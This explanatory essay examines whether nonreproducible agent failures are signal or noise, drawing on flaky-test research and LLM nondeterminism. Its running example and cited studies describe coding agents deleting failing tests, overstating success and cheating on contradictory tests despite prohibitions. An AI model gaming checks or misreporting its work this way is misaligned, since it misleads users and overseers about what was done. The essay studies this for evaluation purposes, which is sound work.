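# Nonreproducible failures in AI agent evaluations: signal or noise

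## What it means for an agent failure not to repeat

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading the results. Developers evaluate agents by giving them tasks with known success conditions and counting how often they succeed. Evaluators regularly see an agent fail a task once and then pass when they run the same task again. Such a failure is nonreproducible, whatever its cause. A common explanation is that the agent is stochastic, meaning that chance affects what it does.

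Suppose a company gives a coding agent the same task 20 times. The agent has to fix a bug that makes one of a software project's automated tests fail. In one attempt, it deletes the failing test and reports success. In the other 19, it fixes the bug and does nothing similar.

Each of the twenty attempts is a run. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that passes the model its messages, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits on time and steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. A fault in the harness can therefore be recorded as a failure of the agent. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the project's files and the machine that holds them. The trajectory is the full record of a run's messages and tool results. The grader is the program, model or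 person that decides whether the run succeeded.

The run with the deletion counts as a failure only because this company's grader restores the original tests before running them. A grader that ran whatever tests it found in the project would pass the run, and the company would record 20 out of 20. Anthropic makes the same distinction between an agent's message and the outcome. A booking agent may end with the message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) raises the risk that a grader relying on the message can reward the report instead of the work. In that study of real development sessions, overstated success was the most common kind of false report.

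The twenty runs are invented, but the behaviour has been observed in a real agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that was asked to update a set of tests. It deleted one that it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then announced that it had converted the tests. Severe overselling of this general kind appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Those sessions cover many different tasks, so estimating how often one agent would do this on one task requires repeating that task.

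### Four claims inside "it was stochastic"

Asked about the deleted test, an engineer might well answer that it was stochastic. That answer can mean any of four things:

- The system is nondeterministic: it can give different results from what its user regards as the same input.
- This failure did not recur when someone tried to repeat it.
- The failure has no specific cause, that is, no findable condition made this run likelier to fail than the others.
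- Nobody needs to do anything about the failure.

It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, and none of the steps is valid.

A nondeterministic system can fail at the same task every time. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* contains a neat demonstration: *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of each of 100 database tasks with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent passed 65 tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three, and gave mixed results on only 7. The system was as nondeterministic on the 28 as on the 7, and its nondeterminism explains none of the 28. (Recurrence does not convict the agent either. When a current model passes none of 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic advises, the likeliest explanation is a broken task.)

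A failure that does not recur may still have a specific cause. *ARIA* (2026) presents an agent that tests the touchscreen systems in cars. Its developers ran six test scenarios five times each under identical conditions, and three gave the same result every time. Most of the variation in the other three came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict, because they hit a step limit or used up their allowed attempts at one stage. The log would help explain such an error, which someone could otherwise call random after seeing a rerun finish. Similarly, the agent might have deleted the test because the machine was overloaded during that one run, the test timed out, and the agent mistook a slow test for a broken one.

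A passing rerun is also weak evidence against a specific cause because it may not recreate the circumstances of the first run. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note that tools read outside data that has since changed, and that the number of times a step runs can differ between attempts. The rerun may never have reached the point where the first run went wrong. And if the agent deletes the test in 5% of runs, a single rerun has a 95% chance of passing even if nothing has changed.

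What would it look like for a failure to have no specific cause? Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a case that comes close. They ran an agent twice on a task from Django, a framework for building websites, with the model's temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks each next token, or piece of text) at 0, where it should always pick the most probable one. The two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens. At the 94th the wording of the model's reasoning differed slightly. One run went on to search a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed; the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. So we know, step by step, how the failed run went wrong. We do not know of anything that made it likelier to go wrong than its twin. (Perhaps narrow searches fail more often in general, but two runs cannot settle that.)

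Suppose the company repeats its own task a thousand times and finds about fifty deletions, spread evenly over machines, hours of the day and everything else it recorded. It has found no condition that singles out the bad runs, but the failure still matters to whoever receives a project with a test missing and a message that all is well. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine on average.

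The cause of one run's failure is also distinct from the cause of the failure rate, which is the probability that a run fails for a stated task, system and set of conditions. Chance may determine which of the twenty runs fails, while something ordinary determines that one of them fails rather than ten.

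## What it means for an agent failure not to repeat

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading the results. Developers evaluate agents by giving them tasks with known success conditions and counting how often they succeed. Evaluators regularly see an agent fail a task and then pass it when they try again. A failure that they cannot make happen again is nonreproducible, whatever its cause. A common explanation is that the agent is stochastic, meaning that chance affects what it does.

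Suppose a company runs a coding agent 20 times on the same task, which is to fix a bug that makes one of a software project's automated tests fail. In one attempt, the agent deletes the failing test and reports success. In the other 19, it fixes the bug and does nothing like that.

Each of the twenty attempts is a run. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that passes the model its messages, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits on time and steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the harness together, so a fault in the harness can be recorded as a failure of the agent. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the project's files and the machine that holds them. The trajectory is the full record of a run's messages and tool results. The grader is the program, model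 or person that decides whether the run succeeded.

The run with the deletion counts as a failure only because this company's grader restores the original tests before running them. A grader that ran whatever tests it found in the project would pass that run, and the company would record 20 out of 20. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between what an agent writes and the outcome. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A grader that relies on the message can reward the report instead of the work, a risk that Dongmei Zhang (2026) raises in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Overstated success was the most common kind of false report in that study of real development sessions.

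The twenty runs are invented, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a real case of the behaviour. An agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then announced that it had converted the tests. Severe overselling of this general kind occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Because the sessions cover many different tasks, these rates do not show how often one agent would do this on one task, which can be measured only by repeating the task.

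### Four claims inside "it was stochastic"

Asked about the deleted test, an engineer might well answer that it was stochastic. That answer can mean any of four things:

- The system is nondeterministic: it can give different results from what its user regards as the same input.
- This failure did not recur when someone tried to repeat it.
- The failure has no specific cause, that is, no findable condition made this run likelier to fail than the others.
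- Everyone can safely ignore the failure.

It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, and none of the steps is valid.

A nondeterministic system can fail at the same task every time. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of each of 100 database tasks with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent passed 65 tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three, and gave mixed results on only 7. Nondeterminism was present throughout, and it explains none of the 28. (Recurrence does not convict the agent either. When a frontier model passes none of 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic advises, the likeliest explanation is a broken task.)

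A failure that does not recur may still have a specific cause. *ARIA* (2026) presents an agent that tests infotainment systems. Its developers ran six test scenarios five times each under identical conditions, and three of the six gave the same result every time. Most of the variation in the other three came from runs that hit a step limit or ran out of attempts at one stage of the process, and so stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. Someone who reran such a scenario and saw it finish could call the earlier error random, but they would learn more by checking the log. The deleted test might have a similar cause. Perhaps the machine was overloaded during that one run, the test timed out, and the agent mistook a slow test for a broken one.

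Another reason a passing rerun is weak evidence against a specific cause is that it may not recreate the circumstances of the first run. Chawla and Koul (2026) note in *Chronicle* that tools read outside data that has since changed, and that the number of times a step runs can differ between attempts. The rerun may never have reached the point where the first run went wrong. And if the agent deletes the test in 5% of runs, a single rerun will pass 19 times out of 20 even if nothing has changed.

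What would it look like for a failure to have no specific cause? Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a case that comes close. They ran an agent twice on a task from Django, a framework for building websites. They had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next token (a word or piece of a word), to 0, where it should always pick the most probable one. The two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens. At the 94th the wording of the model's reasoning differed slightly. One run went on to search a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed; the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. So the record shows, step by step, how the failed run went wrong. It does not show anything that made that run likelier to go wrong than its twin. (Perhaps narrow searches fail more often in general, but two runs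 cannot settle that.)

Now suppose the company repeats its own task a thousand times and finds about fifty deletions, spread evenly over machines, hours of the day and every other condition it recorded, so that none of these distinguishes the bad runs. The failure still matters to anyone who receives a project with a missing test and a message that all is well. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

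Even if chance determines which of the twenty runs fails, there may be an ordinary reason why one fails and not ten. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. All the prompts forbade changing the tests. With the loosest prompt, which also asked the model to pass all tests, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of one set of tasks. With the strictest, which told it to stop and point out any flawed test, it cheated on 1%. An investigator who looked only at runs under a single prompt could not have found this effect, because the prompt was the same in the good runs and the bad ones.

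### Signal and noise depend on the question

Evaluators often call run-to-run variation noise, which is the right word when they want to know which of two models has the higher average score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 tasks, collecting 60,000 trajectories. An agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. An improvement of two or three points, measured from one run of each system, may therefore be due to chance. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) also treats variation as noise. Its main experiment runs each configuration once per task, and it lists nondeterminism as a threat to its conclusions because an agent may have solved any given task by chance. The paper repeats part of the experiment to see how much the totals change.

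From this point of view, the deleted test hardly matters. It counts as one failed task on a benchmark of 500, which changes the score by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

Someone deciding whether to let the agent loose on a real project has a different question, and for that person the variation is the thing to study. Take two agents that both score 50%. One always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half. The other passes every task half the time. Their averages are identical, but a user could learn to work with the former and could never rely on the latter. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that separates them, which they call outcome consistency. For a task that an agent passes in a fraction $p$ of its runs, it is

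$$(2p-1)^2,$$

averaged over all tasks. It equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time, so the two agents score 1 and 0. The company's coding agent, with $p = 0.95$, gets 0.81 on its one task. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks and found outcome consistency low across the board. The measure is silent on what happens in the bad runs, though. An agent that once in twenty runs gives up politely would get the same 0.81.

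An agent's average score can also stay steady while its behaviour varies. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, warns that two runs over the same tasks can give nearly identical scores even though the agent succeeds at different tasks in each. The study therefore counts both the tasks that succeed in at least one of three runs and those that succeed in all three, which are versions of pass@k and pass^k.

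Some researchers reject the word noise outright. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect conditions such as expiry times and rate limits. Of 733 model-task pairs, 86.6% gave the same result in every run. The disagreements clustered on a few tasks with tight timing, and the authors attribute them to differences in the agents' strategy. That explanation is reasonable because the benchmark uses a simulated clock and a deterministic check on the results, which leave little room for the grading to vary. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) likewise treats the randomness of sampling as a source of failures, with a mechanism that researchers can investigate. None of this contradicts Bjarnason and colleagues. If a model gives inconsistent results on eight tasks with tight deadlines, its average score will vary between runs, and anyone ranking models will want to average out that variation,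 while anyone about to use the model for work with a deadline will want to know about those eight tasks.

### Where the variation can enter

A difference between two runs can start in several places. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistics of evaluation, names sampling, hardware, environment and the evaluation procedure itself. Split a little more finely, the list runs as follows:

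- Token sampling: unless the temperature is 0, the software draws each next token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns.
- Numerics: tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which token comes out as the most probable.
- The serving system: the computers that run the model may handle the same request alongside different traffic, or on different hardware.
- Tools and environment: a website changes, a command times out, or an earlier run leaves a file behind.
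- The grader: a model that acts as grader can pass a trajectory on one reading and fail it on the next.

Evaluators can sometimes isolate one of these by holding the others fixed. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, the researchers had a model grade the same saved trajectories three times. The standard deviations of two agents' success rates were 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the runs from scratch, they were 1.21 and 0.70. Three repeats give only rough estimates, and the configurations differed slightly, but regrading alone seems to have changed the scores about as much as repeating the whole process did.

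That sort of experiment measures variation across a benchmark, but a developer with a single failure has less information. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the developer may be unable to tell whether the failure reflects a real defect, chance in sampling, a condition in the environment, or some combination of these.

### Reruns and retries

People run a failed task again for two different purposes. A rerun repeats the task to learn how often it fails, while a retry repeats it to get a success. If the second run succeeds, an evaluator doing a rerun records one failure in two runs, while an evaluator doing a retry replaces the failure with the success. If the coding agent fails in 5% of runs, independently each time, retrying each failure once lowers the apparent failure rate to 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, without improving the agent.

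Retries are sometimes legitimate, since a dropped network connection reveals little about the agent. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can retry a run that stops with an error, and it keeps a record of the original error. But UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a page of the software's documentation, warns that if the error comes from a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger, retrying gives those inputs more attempts than the rest and biases the results upwards. The page recommends checking afterwards whether the retried runs scored differently from the others.

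A retry also requires some sign of failure. The run with the deleted test did not crash, and the agent reported success. Outside an evaluation, no grader would have restored the original tests, so nothing would have prompted anyone to try again.

The company has the grader's verdict and the trajectory. Of its 20 runs, 19 were good and one was bad. It has to decide what the bad run is evidence of, how to investigate it, and what it would need to find before accepting "it was stochastic" as an explanation.

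## What research on flaky software tests found about failures that get dismissed

Software developers were rerunning failed tests long before anyone evaluated an AI agent. An automated test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. Developers run their tests after every change, and if a test that used to pass now fails, they conclude that the change introduced a fault, called a regression. That conclusion follows only if the test always gives the same result on the same code. A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code, while a flaky failure is a single failure that disappeared on rerun. The distinction matters because a test with a long history of flaky failures can still fail when someone breaks the code.

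### What makes a test flaky

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, searched the change histories of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for fixes to flaky tests. They inspected 201 likely fixes from 51 projects and could name a cause for 161. In 45% of those, the test started an operation and did not wait properly for it to finish. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer than that. The developers fixed this by making the test wait until the server responded. Another 20% came from concurrency, where parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. In 12%, the result depended on the order of the tests, because one test left behind a file or setting that another test needed or that caused it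 to fail.

Only 4 of the 161 involved random numbers. One of these tests failed only when a randomly generated byte was 0. The HBase test looks just as random to someone who sees one failure and one pass, but its result depended on how quickly a server started, which a developer could find out. Luo and colleagues studied only flaky tests that someone had tried to fix, which favours causes that people can find. Even so, they could not work out 27 of the changes after several hours on each.

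The ranking of causes differs between programming languages. Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, classified 358 changes that dealt with flaky tests in popular JavaScript projects. Concurrency and improper waiting were again the most common causes, at about 20% each, but the operating system came next at 18% and the network at 13%, while test order was rarely the cause. In the Apache projects, 96% of the flaky tests did not depend on the platform. For Python, Hashemi and colleagues summarise a study by Gruber and colleagues in which test order was the main cause and faults in the testing infrastructure appeared as a new category. Gruber and colleagues ran the tests themselves instead of reading other people's fixes, so they could also detect flakiness that nobody had fixed, which may explain part of the difference. *A Qualitative Study on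 the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) also traces flakiness to infrastructure, outside factors and interactions between a system's components.

In the Apache projects, 24% of the fixes for flaky tests changed the code under test as well as the test, and 94% of those changes repaired a bug. So for more than a fifth of these tests, the intermittent failures were signs of a real fault in the software. In the JavaScript projects, only 8 of the 358 changes, about 2%, touched the code under test. I would not generalise from either number, or use it to dismiss a failure, because both come from tests that somebody chose to deal with. A single project, Node.js, also supplied 467 of the 735 changes that the JavaScript search found.

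### How common flaky failures are at Google

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests had some level of flakiness. An average project had around 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so a team could expect about 15 flaky failures per release. Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, found that 63,000 of 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in a given week. That is under 2%, but it may not be comparable with Micco's 16%, because it covers only one week and Micco gives no period. Listfield also found that 14% of large tests were flaky that week, compared with 0.5% of small ones.

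Micco reported that about 84% of transitions from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Luo and colleagues, citing Micco, attribute only 4.56% of Google's test failures to flaky tests, or 73,000 out of 1.6 million a day. Both figures can be true because a really broken test presumably fails on every run until it is repaired, adding many failures to the daily total but only one transition. The chance that a failure is flaky therefore depends heavily on how it was found, and new failures, the ones developers have to make a decision about, are mostly flaky.

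Under those conditions, Micco writes, developers quite commonly ignore legitimate failures in flaky tests, and some dismiss a failure as flaky and later realise that the code caused it. When a reader of the post asked how many flaky tests were due to a real problem in the product, Google (2016) replied that it kept no accurate count.

### Rerunning until a pass, and quarantine

The most common response to a flaky test, according to Luo and colleagues, is to run it several times and accept a single pass. Google's version in 2016 let developers mark a test as flaky, after which the system reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. If a change introduces a bug that makes such a test fail half the time, the system reports it with probability only 1/8 (three failures in a row). A failure followed by a pass shows that the test sometimes fails on this code, but the policy keeps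 only the pass, which treats a rerun as a retry in the terms used for agents above.

Another common policy is quarantine, in which a team takes the flaky test out of the set that can block a release and repairs it separately. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (Dietrich, Rasheed and Tahir, 2022) quotes the programmer Martin Fowler's advice to quarantine nondeterministic tests and fix them quickly. Google had a tool that automatically quarantined a test once it became too flaky and filed a bug report. Micco warned that this could easily mask a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Repairs may also be slow, since Luo and colleagues calculated that developers took an average of 388 days to fix a flaky test.

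### Gray's case for trying again

A respectable argument for retrying predates the research on flaky tests. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failures of computers made by Tandem, whose machines had to keep running when parts broke, and distinguished two kinds of software bug. A Bohrbug, named after the solid atom of Niels Bohr's model, causes a failure every time the program repeats the operation. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, goes away when someone looks at it.

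Gray conjectured that most bugs in mature software are Heisenbugs. Reviews, testing and months of use weed out the faults that always recur. The remaining faults occur only under unusual conditions, such as full storage, a lost signal or two operations in an unlucky order. If the program returns to a clean state and retries, those conditions have probably changed a little, and the operation succeeds. To check this, Gray examined the error logs of one program on several dozen systems. Whenever one of the program's processes detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. Only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry.

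Retrying was therefore the right way to keep those systems running. Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, and wanted the system to survive them. Gray never concluded that the other 131 faults were harmless or had no cause. By this account, we should expect retries to succeed even when a real bug in mature software caused the failure, so a developer learns little from a successful retry about whether the code has a bug.

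Gray's remedy also has conditions. Each process has to be fail-fast, meaning it checks its own work and stops as soon as it detects an error, before it can pass on a wrong result. The system needs transactions, groups of operations that take effect completely or not at all, so that it can undo half-finished work before retrying. The software also has to be mature. About a third of the failures that customers reported to Tandem were recurring problems in new products.

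### The argument for dismissal, tested on Chromium

A developer who dismisses a flaky failure reasons roughly like this:

- This test is flaky.
- Flaky tests give false alarms.
- So this failure is a false alarm.

If "flaky tests give false alarms" means that all their failures are false alarms, the argument is valid but the premise is false, because a change can break the code that a flaky test checks. If it means that most are, the premise may well be true, but the conclusion is only probable.

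Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, measured what would happen if a project automated this reasoning. They used 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source web browser, from nine months of 2022. Each build is one round of testing on a new version of the code. When a test fails, Chromium's system reruns it up to five times. If the test passes on any rerun, the system labels it flaky and lets the build go ahead. If it fails every time, the system reports a failure, and Haben and colleagues count the test as having revealed a fault.

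They then trained a program to predict which tests are flaky from the words in the tests' source code, a popular method in this field. It learned from the first 8,000 builds, and they tried it on the failures in the last 2,000:

| | Predicted flaky | Predicted not flaky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky failures | 215,068 | 2,435 | 217,503 |
| Fault-triggering failures | 1,768 | 552 | 2,320 |

When the program predicted "flaky", it was right 99.2% of the time. But it also predicted "flaky" for 1,768 of the 2,320 fault-triggering failures, so a team that trusted it would have ignored 76.2% of them.

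Both figures are possible because almost every failure in the data was flaky. A rule that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. A prediction of "flaky" lowered the chance that a failure was fault-triggering only from 1.06% to 0.82%, so the 99.2% figure gives little more reason to dismiss a failure than the base rate already did.

The 76.2% is made up of two groups. In 56.2% of all fault-triggering failures, the test had no earlier record of flakiness, and the program was wrong to call it flaky. In another 20%, the test had been flaky before, so the label was correct, but the failure still came from a real fault. A better predictor of flaky tests could reduce the first group but not the second.

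Across all 10,000 builds, 897 of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault (38.3%) were flaky in at least one other build. The authors base their statement that flaky tests reveal more than a third of regression faults on this figure, but it is a share of tests, not faults, and one fault can make many tests fail. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a fault-revealing test, every such test had been flaky in some other build. A team that ignored all tests with a flaky record would have received no warning in nearly three quarters of those builds.

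However, 22,477 of the 23,374 flaky tests never revealed a fault in those nine months, so developers who believe that flaky tests mostly waste their time are right. Catching more of the real failures also meant more false alarms. When Haben and colleagues trained the program on individual failures instead of on tests, the share of missed faults fell to 20.3%, but the program also wrongly flagged roughly 19,000 flaky failures. Adding how long the test ran and how often it had recently been flaky cut those false alarms to about 2,800, but the share of missed faults went back up to 42.3%.

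An important limit of the study is that its rerun rule treats intermittent faults as flaky. A fault counts as real only if the test fails on the first run and on all five reruns. A bug that makes a test fail half the time would meet that standard once in 64 attempts, and the system would otherwise label its failures flaky. In one example from the study, a Chromium test checks that the browser can print a page with an oversized graphic without crashing. The test timed out after 31 seconds, then passed on the rerun in 15, so the system labeled it flaky. According to the developers, the test uses so much memory that the graphics process intermittently runs out and crashes. Someone has to investigate the failure to decide whether to blame the test for using too much memory or the browser for crashing.

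Nobody knows how many of the 1.8 million flaky failures in the data came from faults of this sort. The data may also contain errors in the other direction, since a flaky test can fail six times in a row by chance. Haben and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no number of reruns can prove a test is not flaky.

### Failures that come in clusters

The reasoning so far treats each flaky failure as a separate event. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, checked whether that is true. They used records of 10,000 runs of the full test suites of 24 Java projects, which contained 810 flaky tests. For each pair of tests they compared the sets of runs in which each one failed, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard distance:

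$$J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The distance between two tests is 0 if they always failed in the same runs and 1 if they never failed in the same run. If one test failed in three runs and another failed in those three and two more, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The researchers then grouped tests that were close together. Of the 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a cluster, and the clusters contained 13.5 tests on average. But only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any clusters, and one project had a single cluster of 113 tests.

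Four of the authors read the error messages to find what the tests in each cluster had in common. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and unreliable outside services or software contributed to 14. They failed to identify a cause for only two clusters.

Two tests in the Ambari project failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000. If the two sets of 8 failures had been independent, the chance of an exact match would have been about $4 \times 10^{-28}$. The underlying error in both tests was a refused network connection. Someone who saw one of these failures and reran the test would have had a 99.92% chance of a pass, and might reasonably have called the failure random. They could have found the cause at once by checking what else had failed in the same run and with what error, whereas rerunning the test would hardly ever have shown it.

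Clustering also changes how failures are distributed across runs. If each of the 1,000 tests in Micco's project fails 1.5% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of a run with no failures is less than one in a million. If the tests instead fail together in 74 groups of 13 or 14, about a third of runs have no failures. The average is still 15 failures per run, but they arrive in batches, and a developer who investigates one failure in a batch may explain all of them.

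(The records come from *FlakeFlagger*, an earlier project on predicting flakiness. Its authors report in *Flaky Test Dataset to Accompany "FlakeFlagger"* that even 10,000 runs failed to expose some flaky tests.)

### Can anyone dismiss failures safely?

Apple's experience suggests that a company can reduce flakiness with little loss in fault detection. Haben and colleagues describe a service that Kowalczyk and colleagues built at Apple, which scores each test by how often and how unpredictably its result changes between versions of the code. Using it, Apple reportedly cut flakiness by 44% and lost less than 1% of its ability to detect faults.

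That is far from missing 76.2% of fault-triggering failures, but the two systems do different jobs. Apple's service ranks tests so that developers can see which are the worst and follow the trend, whereas the Chromium experiment classified each failure. If a few very flaky tests cause much of the trouble, a company can deal with those and leave the rest alone. This would explain the gap, though the summary in Haben and colleagues is too short to confirm it. Apple's result supports managing the worst tests, but it doesn't justify dismissing a particular failure because the test has failed before.

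Other methods use evidence from the failed run itself. Dietrich and colleagues built a tool that checks for signs of a network problem when a test fails. If it finds them, it marks the test as skipped and records why. The reasoning is that the test implicitly assumes a working network, so its result means nothing without one. This gives developers a reason to dismiss that particular failure, and others can check the reason. Dismissing it could still hide a bug in how the product handles a lost connection. Google had a tool that monitored changes in how flaky a test was and tried to identify the code change responsible. Such a tool lets developers tolerate individual failures and still notice when a test's failure rate rises from one run in a hundred to one in ten.

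### How far the comparison with agents goes

Much of the research on flaky tests applies to agent evaluations, where the agent takes the place of the code under test, and the task, environment and grader together take the place of the test. Agents depend on networks, time limits and clean file systems just as tests do, so the same faults can make their failures look random. Listfield's finding about size is also a concern, because a single agent run can involve far more components than an ordinary test. As with software tests, a history of flakiness doesn't justify dismissing a new failure. Suppose an agent has passed and failed a task on and off for months, and a new version of the model begins to fail it for a new reason. It would be true that the task has always been flaky, but that would be a bad reason to ignore the failure. An evaluator would do better to ask which other runs failed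 at the same time and what they had in common.

Gray's case for retrying applies less well to AI agents. The coding agent that deleted a failing test and reported success did the opposite of failing fast, and there was no transaction-like mechanism to restore the file before a retry.

A mixed result is weaker evidence of a fault in an agent evaluation than in an ordinary software test. Developers intend most programs to be deterministic, so if a test passes and fails on the same code, something about the test, the code or the environment is not as they intended, and they have good reason to expect a cause they can remove. In the Apache study, all the fixes for concurrency and test order removed the flakiness completely. An agent usually generates text by sampling, so it can pass and fail the same task while every component works as designed. An investigator may find no specific cause, and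 a successful fix may only make the failure rarer. The closest comparison in ordinary software is a program built on machine-learning or probabilistic tools. Randomness was the most common cause of flaky tests in a study of such programs by Dutta and colleagues, as summarised by Hashemi and colleagues, but it caused only 4 of the 161 Apache cases.

This difference makes "it was stochastic" a more plausible explanation for an agent's failure than for a program's, but "it was a false alarm" a less plausible one. Developers call a test failure a false alarm when the test failed although the code was fine. The agent really did delete the test, so the failure that the company's grader reported was not a false alarm.

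## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

When two runs of the same task diverge, either something outside the model differed, such as the time a test took, or the model continued the same text with a different token. Software for running models usually picks tokens at random by design, so evaluators should expect some variation in tokens. But tokens also differ when the randomness is switched off, and why this happens affects what a nonreproducible failure can mean.

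### Sampling and temperature

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the coding agent that sometimes deletes a test must choose between two tokens, "fix" with a score of 3 and "delete" with a score of 0. (Real decisions seldom depend on a single token, but the arithmetic is the same for each one.) At temperature 1, the agent picks "delete" with probability $1/(1+e^3)$, or 4.7%. At temperature 0.5, the probability falls to 0.25%. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. The agent would then fix the bug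 every time. If the scores were reversed, it would delete the test every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an agent more consistent, whether the action it favors is right or wrong.

The random draws come from a formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. On most servers, however, reusing the seed doesn't make a run repeatable. Neither does setting the temperature to 0, even though the run then involves no random draws.

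### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds every result to fit. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 does the same again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240:

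$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 \qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240$$

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme example. A program added up the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time. Their true sum is zero, but the program got 102 different answers, all of them tiny.

A model's scores come from many long sums, so the order of addition can change their last few digits. That doesn't explain why two identical requests would add their numbers in different orders.

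### Why the order changes between identical requests

Models mostly run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. A popular but mistaken explanation was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation in a passage that He quotes as an example of the mistake. The programmer Willison (2025) admitted to having believed it, along with many others.

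He tested the idea by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. The results were bit-for-bit identical, even though the cores worked in parallel and rounded as usual. Adding results in the order they arrive requires an "atomic add" operation, which the typical forward pass (the computation that turns text into scores) doesn't contain. Programmers have found efficient ways to split a sum across cores and still combine the parts in a fixed order. So if a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, its forward pass produces the same numbers.

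The user, however, controls only one of those requests. Servers collect requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and process them together, and the size of the batch affects the arithmetic:

1. Other people's traffic determines how many requests are in the batch.
2. The batch size determines how the software divides the work. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small one, that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results.
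3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and with it the rounding.
4. The scores shift slightly, and occasionally a different token comes out on top.

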